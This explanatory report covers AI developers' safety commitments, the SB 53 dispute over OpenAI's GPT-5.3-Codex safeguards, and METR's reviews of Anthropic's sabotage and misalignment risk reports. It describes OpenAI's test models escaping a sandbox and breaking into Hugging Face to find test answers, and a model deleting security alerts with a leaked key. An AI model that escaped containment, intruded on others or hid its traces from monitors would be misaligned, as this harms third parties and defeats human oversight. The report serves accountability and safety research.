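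In Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the French summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker. The group found that ten of the 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

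If ten companies fell short, the other six did everything they had promised, yet none of them earned better than a B-. The Midas Project evidently graded the quality of the frameworks as well as whether they existed. It found the thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. That criticism is reasonable, and SaferAI's later scores support it. But the count of ten is more useful than the grades to a reader who only wants to know who kept the promise.

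METR says four more companies have joined since the summit. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what all twenty had published by late 2025.

| What the company had published | Original signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Something narrower | IBM, Samsung | None |
| No framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, Minimax |

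IBM had summarised its existing rules for AI without addressing severe risks, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. So ten months after the deadline, six of the original 16 companies had no full framework. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, still had none when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026.

Some companies that did publish frameworks have since moved away from another Seoul promise. In the fourth commitment, companies agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. That commitment makes no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's current policies do. According to Axios, reviewers for the AI Safety Index said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

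The companies have a good defence for what look like four broken promises. The Seoul text describes all eight commitments as approaches that "may evolve", provided that the companies publicly explain the changes, as Anthropic did. The commitments are very hard to break because companies can revise them by giving reasons, and they also set the thresholds themselves.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known dispute over these promises concerned a missing system card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "preview" in late March 2025 without a system card, and said that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". When *Fortune* asked, a spokesperson replied on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

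A week later Google still had not published a report. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, write that Google had agreed at the White House to publish reports on major new models, including safety tests, significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing. It had made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 and again in Seoul. Google also didn't answer *Fortune*'s questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

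Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, three weeks after the model's release. The six-page card said that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google told *Fortune* any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

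Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card "meager" and suggested that Google either hadn't finished its safety tests or had adopted a policy of withholding results until full release. The card's account of when reports would appear fits the second explanation better but doesn't rule out the first. Another critic pointed out in Dataconomy (2025) that Google's last report on dangerous capabilities dated from June 2024 and covered a model announced that February.

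Google published a longer report in late June. The largest protest came in August, when 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that called Google's delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside testers for each release. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and others had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

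Whether Google broke its word depends on the promise. Google has a defence on timing, because the passages its critics quoted set no deadline for a report. The parliamentarians' first two demands would fill this gap. Calling the model a preview is a weaker excuse, since Google was offering it widely to American college students. A reasonable reader of the White House commitments would have expected the report to come with the model, and Google must have known that.

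The complaint about outside testers is stronger. The eighth Seoul commitment requires companies to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders help to assess their models' risks. A company may involve no outsiders, but it has to say so. Google avoided the question in April and answered it only partly in its August statement, without saying whether the British institute had tested the model before or after its release.

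Like Google, OpenAI has published safety reports late or not at all. It released its Deep Research tool weeks before the system card, and published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". The White House text gives OpenAI some support, because the version it signed covers models more powerful than "the current industry frontier" and lists GPT-4 among the examples. GPT-4.1 probably counts if "current" means July 2023, but not if the frontier moves as new models appear, because OpenAI had already released better ones.

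### Grok 4

xAI had promised less than Google. It never signed the White House commitments, but in Seoul it affirmed that it would follow best practices that included publicly reporting its models' capabilities and limitations. There was also the commitment in its own safety framework to share test results.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission publicly within days, and an adviser to xAI said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card in late August, about six weeks after the release.

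That was twice as long as Google took to publish its first card, and xAI couldn't call Grok 4 a preview. It could still point out that neither the Seoul nor the White House text sets a deadline for publishing a report. The adviser's statement was some reassurance that tests had taken place, but nobody outside the company could see the results until August.

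## The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI under California law

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, a penalty that doesn't exist for promises companies made in Seoul. Within six weeks, The Midas Project, which ran the Seoul Tracker, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires.

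The Midas Project has the better reading of the framework. Whether OpenAI broke the law is harder to say, because that also depends on what happened inside the company.

### What SB 53 requires

The main duties in SB 53 fall on developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, roughly defined as risks of killing more than 50 people or destroying $1 billion of property. They must then follow the framework and not mislead anyone about whether they do.

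The company largely decides what the framework contains. *California SB 53* (2025) describes its aim as more transparency and says that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, said the law basically asks a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

Under section 22757.15 of the California Business and Professions Code (2025), a large developer can be penalised for failing to publish or send a required document, making a forbidden statement, failing to report a serious incident, or failing to comply with its own framework. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, by the lawyers Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025), gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. The attorney general enforces the penalties (law firm Morrison Foerster, *California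 enacts AI safety transparency regulation*, 2025), so a watchdog can publicise a suspected violation and hope that the attorney general takes it up.

Lawmakers amended the bill to cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and to exempt misleading statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. As the analysis describes it, the exemption covers only statements, so a company that sincerely misread its own framework could have a defence for what it said about its compliance, but not obviously for failing to comply.

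### The disputed clause

OpenAI set out its cybersecurity rules in a table with columns for the High threshold, its risks and the required safeguards. For a model that reaches High, the table requires security controls, protection against misuse if OpenAI releases the model, and "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". The last requirement addresses the risk that a model widely used by OpenAI's own staff might act against the company's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company.

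According to the middle column, a model able to get around OpenAI's sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those needed for a cyberattack, without a human directing them. The dispute is over whether this condition also limits the requirement in the last column.

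This did not matter in practice until 5 February 2026, when OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. The card's introduction describes the rating as "activating the associated safeguards".

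### Five premises

The Midas Project's case, set out step by step, needs five premises:

1. SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow its published safety framework, which in February was the Preparedness Framework.
2. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment whenever OpenAI makes large-scale internal use of a model that is High in cybersecurity.
3. GPT-5.3-Codex counts as High.
4. OpenAI was using it internally on a large scale.
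5. OpenAI did not have safeguards of the required standard.

If all five are true, OpenAI failed to comply with its own framework.

In its reply to *Fortune*, OpenAI did not contest the first premise (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nor did it argue that the High rating was only a precaution and so triggered nothing. That argument would have been hard to make because OpenAI had already announced that the rating had activated safeguards. The fourth premise is likely true. Although the framework doesn't define "large-scale", the system card mentions GPT-5.3-Codex among the models in internal use and describes a system that monitors all use of Codex inside the company through its standard tools.

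OpenAI nearly conceded the fifth point. It monitored internal use asynchronously, checking what a model had done after the fact. OpenAI wrote that such monitoring could not prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which it explains why its protections are sufficient.

*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's account for The Midas Project, suggests an additional charge, that the introduction to OpenAI's document could be misleading. Gallagher contrasts the introduction's claim about activating safeguards with an acknowledgement on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. This charge is weaker than the main one, since OpenAI disclosed the gap in the same document and could invoke the good-faith exemption.

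That leaves the second premise, and OpenAI's defence is mostly about that.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It had already given the core of its answer in a note in the system card. OpenAI wrote there that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous and could give the impression that every internal deployment of a High model needed the extra safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when high cyber capability comes with long-range autonomy, and promised to make this explicit in future versions.

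The company also said that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson said the model had gone through the full testing and governance process and had not shown this ability on "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding. OpenAI used proxy evaluations, which measure something related to the ability in question, because it had no robust test of long-range autonomy itself. The system card gives TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks, as an example. OpenAI added that its monitoring suggested the model had little tendency to misbehave.

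The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before releasing the model. This is fair, because SB 53 lets companies revise their frameworks and OpenAI had published this one ten months earlier. Still, OpenAI raised the problem itself, where its critics were certain to look.

### Which reading fits the text

OpenAI's reading has some support. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and OpenAI writes elsewhere in the framework that it first identifies how a risk could arise and then chooses safeguards to address it. The only misalignment risk in the cybersecurity row involves long-range autonomy, so one might think that a model without it poses no such risk to guard against.

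But the requirement already states a condition, large-scale internal deployment, that doesn't include autonomy. If autonomy were also meant to be a condition, whoever wrote the table could have included it in the same sentence.

An appendix to the framework creates a bigger problem for OpenAI. It lists five claims the company can use to show that it has dealt with the risk from a misaligned model. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which OpenAI would support with tests of long-range autonomy. This makes sense on The Midas Project's reading, where a High model triggers the requirement and OpenAI can meet it by showing that the model can't act alone. On OpenAI's reading, the requirement applies only to models that do have long-range autonomy, so the company could hardly ever use this claim. The appendix is only illustrative, but such a claim would be an odd example to include.

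The two readings put the burden of proof on different parties. If the requirement applies only to models with autonomy, OpenAI has no obligation until someone shows that the model has it. If lack of autonomy is one way to meet the requirement, OpenAI has to show that the model lacks it, and OpenAI admits that it has no robust test for this.

Other readers mostly sided with The Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me", and Gallagher reports that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The most useful outside reading comes from AI Lab Watch, which had no stake in the dispute and wrote before it began. When OpenAI published the framework in 2025, AI Lab Watch wrote that a High rating in cybersecurity "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. It read the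 clause much as The Midas Project later did, but without complete confidence.

The Midas Project's reading also makes the alleged violation look less serious in one respect, because OpenAI could have tried to comply by putting its proxy tests and its experts' opinions into a Safeguards Report on internal use. If that evidence was good enough, OpenAI failed only to write the report, but if it wasn't, staff were using a model without the protections it needed.

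### Whether the model could act alone

The best evidence for OpenAI comes from Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex before release. The model completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios it was given. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes partial progress, such as finding a plausible way in, but reports that the model consistently failed to keep its reasoning coherent across stages or to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong. These failures make it unlikely that the model could run a long attack unaided.

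But in OpenAI's own tests, the model solved 12 of 15 scenarios in simulated networks, compared with eight for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario, the model set off security alerts, found a key in a log that OpenAI's testers had left exposed, and used the key to delete the alerts. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project also pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

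OpenAI's definitions also create a tension. A model can reach High by automating cyber operations from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. Long-range autonomy means carrying out enough steps to realise a High threat, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The two differ because long-range autonomy includes deceiving people where an attack requires it, and a model can also reach High just by finding and exploiting important flaws. But OpenAI said it couldn't rule out start-to-finish automation of attacks, which makes it difficult to be confident that the model lacks long-range autonomy.

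OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having High capability because it couldn't rule that out, but it accepted evidence that the model lacked autonomy even though it had no good test for it. Given Irregular's results, the model probably couldn't have run a serious attack on its own, but OpenAI had not shown this to the standard its appendix suggests.

### What outsiders can't check

Several facts that would help decide the case are not public. The system card omits the results from the autonomy proxies, the score that would have counted as a fail, the number of staff who used the model, and the work they gave it. The safeguards report it summarises is about misuse by customers. OpenAI's remark about its monitoring implies, but doesn't quite confirm, that the company never wrote a safeguards report for internal use.

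It is also unclear when OpenAI decided what the clause meant. Drafts from 2025 might show that OpenAI always had autonomy in mind, which would make the ambiguity an honest drafting mistake. They might equally show that nobody thought of the narrower meaning until a model reached the threshold. According to the framework, OpenAI documents the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and lets employees request summaries, so there should be records of what the group knew about GPT-5.3-Codex.

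SB 53 does little to make such records public. Lawmakers removed assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements, and companies instead send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The dispute is about internal use, the area where the law gives the public the least information.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Before the allegation, OpenAI had already subpoenaed The Midas Project, Encode and at least five other nonprofits that had criticised it, in 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk was funding its critics or coordinating with them, and it pointed out that Encode had filed a brief in the case on Musk's side.

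Johnston said Musk had never funded The Midas Project. He said OpenAI had demanded practically every document the group had about the company's governance and investors, and that insurers later declined to cover the group. Calvin said OpenAI had also asked Encode for its private communications about SB 53, which seem to have little to do with Musk's finances.

A company facing a hostile lawsuit from a billionaire has a legitimate interest in knowing who is paying for the campaign against it. But a small nonprofit has to find a lawyer whether or not the request is reasonable. Both Johnston and Calvin therefore had a personal grievance against OpenAI by February 2026. The framework is public, so readers can check their interpretation of the clause without having to trust them.

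### After February

When *Fortune* asked about the allegation, the attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny one. A week later, Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). His office was investigating xAI at the time over sexual images generated by Grok. The previous autumn, it had announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". It would need such staff to judge a claim about long-range autonomy.

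Even a successful case might not have cost OpenAI much. Gallagher compares the maximum fine of $1 million per violation with the company's $730 billion valuation. In proportion, that is like fining someone worth $730,000 one dollar. The fine alone is a poor deterrent, although several violations would cost more and a finding that OpenAI broke the first law of its kind would be embarrassing.

The promised clarification was slow to arrive, since OpenAI was still rewriting the Preparedness Framework in mid-August. A complaint about a newer model would probably have to start instead from the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote separately for legal purposes. Gallagher objects to a similar split at Anthropic, which published a thinner Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 just before the law took effect and kept its more detailed promises in a voluntary policy. Lawyers will advise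 a company to file less if the law binds it to whatever it files.

### The Hugging Face intrusion and the state's lawsuit

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off, in a sandbox whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might have the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own testing.

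SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state only if the incidents injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

Johnston connected the incident to the February dispute in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026). He told *Fortune* that OpenAI had said in February that its model lacked long-range autonomy, but the one behind this hack plainly had it, "so where are the safeguards now". The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, so their behaviour is little evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do five months earlier. But Johnston's question is a good one because it uses OpenAI's own reading. If high cyber capability and long-range autonomy together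 trigger the safeguards, these models should have had them once they were in wide internal use. OpenAI could reply that a sandbox test is not large-scale deployment. It did not answer *Fortune*'s specific questions about whether the models had crossed its Critical threshold, and said it would publish a technical report after a review.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for incidents such as breaking into computer systems, and to better secure the whole development process. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) links this request to Hugging Face and doesn't mention The Midas Project's allegation. It quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI company, who warned that the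 cost could form a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals, but thought the protections might be necessary anyway. The rules would have that effect only if lawmakers also extended them to companies below the $500 million threshold.

The same month, Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident. At the end of September he served a subpoena on OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The department said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law. This monitoring could cover the February allegation, but the department didn't say so.

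Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026), the state blames the lack of safeguards for the intrusion. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also calls OpenAI a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that harms the community at large.

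The state's accusation closely resembles the Midas Project's February complaint about missing safeguards on a model that OpenAI used internally. The similarity doesn't show that the complaint led to the lawsuit, since an AI system breaking into another company would have attracted the attorney general's attention anyway. A court could also decide the case without ruling on what OpenAI's table meant.

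## How AI Lab Watch and METR test safety claims

OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex depended on whether some indirect tests were enough to show that the model couldn't act alone. Developers draw similar conclusions in most system cards and risk reports, and a reviewer can check each one against the evidence for it. Zach Stein-Perlman used public documents to do this on AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, two websites he ran alone. METR does it for Anthropic with access to unpublished material. In October 2026, METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing that material than it would have from the public evidence alone.

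### AI Lab Watch's list of good actions

Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in 2024 without funding or institutional backing. He listed actions he thought developers should take to make AI safer, then checked which ones each company was taking. The actions fell into categories such as risk assessment, deployment, training, security, internal governance and research on alignment, which means getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend. Within each category, he gave more points to the actions he thought mattered more. According to one reader, whistleblower policies were worth 30% of the internal governance points and avoiding non-disparagement agreements was worth 20%.

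Stein-Perlman wanted criteria that anyone could apply with few judgment calls, so he favored specific measures, such as whether a company checks who its customers are. A company whose models aren't dangerous yet might sensibly delay those checks. Stein-Perlman agreed that the criterion should also accept a company that was ready to start them and had set a reasonable threshold for doing so. He left this out because he didn't think it would change any company's score. That was a practical choice for one person with limited time, but it made his written rules cruder than his views.

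Most companies scored very badly. Microsoft got 1% for risk assessment in the first version. By summer 2025, Stein-Perlman thought that companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were doing "basically nothing on safety".

The most detailed objections came from a reader at the Center for AI Safety, who was surprised by Microsoft's score of 1% because the company had promised the White House that it would check for dangers. But a promise to test is weak evidence of testing, and the reader also complained that the site gave too many points for voluntary promises. The reader's better objection was that the security scores seemed backwards, since Microsoft and Google have protected valuable data for far longer than Anthropic and OpenAI have existed.

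The reader also thought the site focused too much on AI systems escaping human control and too little on biological weapons. A company earned twice as many points for having someone work on "scalable oversight" (ways for people to supervise models more capable than themselves) as for red-teaming, and it could earn more credit for similar research in two other categories. Stein-Perlman found the comments very helpful but disputed some of the facts. When another reader asked for a way to change the weights, he offered to make a spreadsheet, which would at least let people worried about different dangers work out their own totals.

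### Stein-Perlman's doubts about the numbers

Stein-Perlman later rewrote the scorecard from scratch so that readers could click on any score to see the information behind it. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why, in that case, it had so many numbers, he answered that they were much better than nothing and better than any substitute then available, and that he knew of no good way to play them down without losing what they conveyed.

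One of the site's designers defended the numbers more modestly, saying that without them readers would face a huge amount of prose. The designer argued that a table shows readers where companies differ most and where scores are unusually low or high, so they can then read about those cases.

This works if readers click through. Another reader, who liked the breakdown but wanted the percentages gone, asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. A score of 37% means the company has earned 37% of the points on one informed person's list, weighted as he saw fit. It doesn't mean the company is 37% safe, or that a company with 74% is half as likely to cause a disaster. When the first version came out, a reader warned against this confusion, pointing out that a company could rank first and still pose a risk that reasonable people would find unacceptable.

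### AI Safety Claims

On his second site, Stein-Perlman examined companies' safety claims about particular models. In his view, a developer can show that a model is safe by showing either that it lacks dangerous capabilities or that it is safe despite having them. Until the spring of 2025, developers relied on the first approach, and Stein-Perlman argued that their test reports didn't support their claims that models lacked dangerous biological capabilities. Then Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each said that their best models might have such capabilities. From then on, their case for safety depended on safeguards against misuse and on security to prevent theft of the models' weights.

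xAI reported that its model refused almost all harmful requests even without filters. In its tests the model answered 0% of them by default and 1% when the testers used a jailbreak. If those figures described the model that customers were using, it should have turned down a plain request for help with a chemical weapon, and Stein-Perlman found that it didn't. Perhaps xAI's test questions left out requests of that sort, or perhaps the tested model behaved differently from the released one. He also allowed for a more innocent explanation, that xAI had deliberately chosen narrow safeguards that worked where they mattered most. xAI had said that it used "filters" against weapons-related abuse, but not what they were or how well they worked, so readers had no way to choose between these explanations.

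This criticism required only a public report and a product that anyone could try. Google DeepMind's report contained almost nothing about safeguards, and didn't even mention that the company used classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous answers. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a reasonable plan and decent evidence that their safeguards were robust, though neither had made a complete case.

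Security was harder to judge from outside. Anthropic said it was highly protected against most attackers, including organised criminals and corporate spies. However, its standard made an exception for insiders who had access to the systems that handle model weights, or who could request it. Stein-Perlman argued that this probably covered a lot of people, and that a company vulnerable to many insiders is vulnerable to outsiders too. He also noticed that Anthropic had added the exception just before it had to meet the standard, and presumed that it couldn't have met the old one. The wording and date of the change were public, but he had no way to check his explanation for it.

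He found Google DeepMind's security claim entirely believable, even though the company didn't justify it, because the claim was so modest. He also thought the claimed level of security was too low for the company's current models, so an accurate claim didn't guarantee that a model was safe.

Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute has since extended his list of safety research for its own index, but his scores and criticisms don't cover models released after that summer.

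### METR's first reviews of Anthropic

A month later, Anthropic published its first report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work or act against human interests. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not fully negligible. They described the report as practice for duties that the company's scaling policy might later impose. Anthropic released it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

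For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without the redactions, so METR could see exactly what the public would not. Anthropic did much the same for Claude Opus 4.6, the next model in the series to get such a report. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of that report in March 2026 because Anthropic had revised it in the meantime. METR also used its own evidence, and the full review (METR, 2026) lists its measurements of how long a software task the model could complete, along with early results from tests it hadn't published.

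The May 2026 review shows most clearly how METR judges a conclusion separately from the argument for it. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". The reasoning also had a gap, because AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it could do all of it.

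METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because Opus 4.6 had been out for some time by then, METR had run its own tests, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field. A rater that graded only the conclusion would have missed the problem with Anthropic's argument, and one that graded only the argument might have wrongly inferred that the model was dangerous.

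### The terms in autumn 2026

METR published three more assessments of Anthropic between September and November 2026, each on different terms.

| Published | Subject | What METR worked from | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Ability of Claude Mythos 5.1 to do AI research | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and ten business days of access for testing | Could review and edit it; METR approved the final version |
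| 20 October | Risk from misaligned models | The internal version of Anthropic's August risk report | Could veto or redact it; did neither |
| 5 November | Speed-up of AI research, and the risks | The private risk report and extensive other non-public data | Could redact non-public information; removed most of what METR found most informative |

The September text is the least independent of the three because Anthropic could edit it before it appeared in the company's own system card. METR (2026) discloses this in a note at the top. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had more freedom in practice when they wrote the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic asked for no redactions, and its comments led to small changes in the review's wording and method but changed none of its conclusions. But they wrote the review knowing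 that Anthropic could block it.

The October review, though important, was also narrow. METR calls it "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report, which gives a fuller version of Anthropic's argument than the public one. METR checked whether that argument held together but did not inspect the company.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic had become less confident over the year. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in its August report.

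Anthropic builds its argument from eight claims. One is that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities. Several concern the models' dispositions. Anthropic argues that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that it would very likely have noticed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. Others concern safeguards, which Anthropic expects would probably contain the damage from a model that misbehaves only in certain situations. It rates containment as only "somewhat likely" for a model with hidden misalignment in everything it does. The remaining claims are that Anthropic has considered the dangers thoroughly enough and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

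The strength of this design is that it can still prevent harm if one part fails. A model with bad aims may be too weak to act on them, and if it is strong enough, monitoring may catch it.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk as of July 2026 was low. Jurkovic and colleagues based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and put much less weight on alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

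These judgments are consistent, because a reviewer who knows little about a model's intentions can still be fairly relaxed about the risk if the model can't do much damage. In Stein-Perlman's terms, METR accepted that the models lacked dangerous capabilities but was not persuaded that they would be safe if they had them. Anthropic, however, is working hard to make its models more capable. Each improvement removes some of the reassurance that METR accepted and makes the safety case depend more on the arguments that did not convince it.

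Anthropic concedes much of this. In its list of limitations, it acknowledges that models may have stronger hidden abilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they grow. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may be useful but isn't independent, because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

### The withheld examples

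Anthropic has systems that monitor what its models do inside the company. Some check activity afterwards, and others can block an action before it happens. The internal report included examples that Anthropic had removed from the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the most important finding for anyone who rates companies from public documents.

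Even a careful outsider who reasoned perfectly from the public report would therefore have formed too good an opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. Stein-Perlman could catch xAI because its product didn't match its report, but customers can't use a product to test how a company monitors its own models.

Anthropic's public version gave readers some warning by disclosing a case in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources, one of the incidents Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*. But readers couldn't learn how the disclosed problems compared with the withheld ones.

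Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold such examples, since a detailed account of weak monitoring could help someone, possibly including a future model, evade it. METR's finding doesn't imply that Anthropic cut them to look better. Either way, METR could warn readers that the public evidence was too flattering but couldn't show them by how much, so they have to decide how far to trust METR.

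### More access, more redaction

On 15 October, five days before METR's review appeared, Anthropic announced much deeper access for outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it would let outsiders see the information and publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

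Anthropic also gave up its veto, according to Сизов's Ukrainian-language article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). It can still require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

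This is an improvement because readers can see a redaction and ask about it, whereas a veto can suppress a finding without readers knowing it existed.

The first big test of METR's wider access came in November, with an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their contents.

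METR says Anthropic's rights covered any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. If the narrower terms apply to the embedded team's later work, its reports should have fewer omissions.

Redaction matters more here than it would for a simple measurement, because an outsider who saw the hidden evidence might reasonably reach a different conclusion. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

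One part of the private report did become public, and it shows how much wording can matter. Anthropic said in its public report in August that AI was speeding up its research by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

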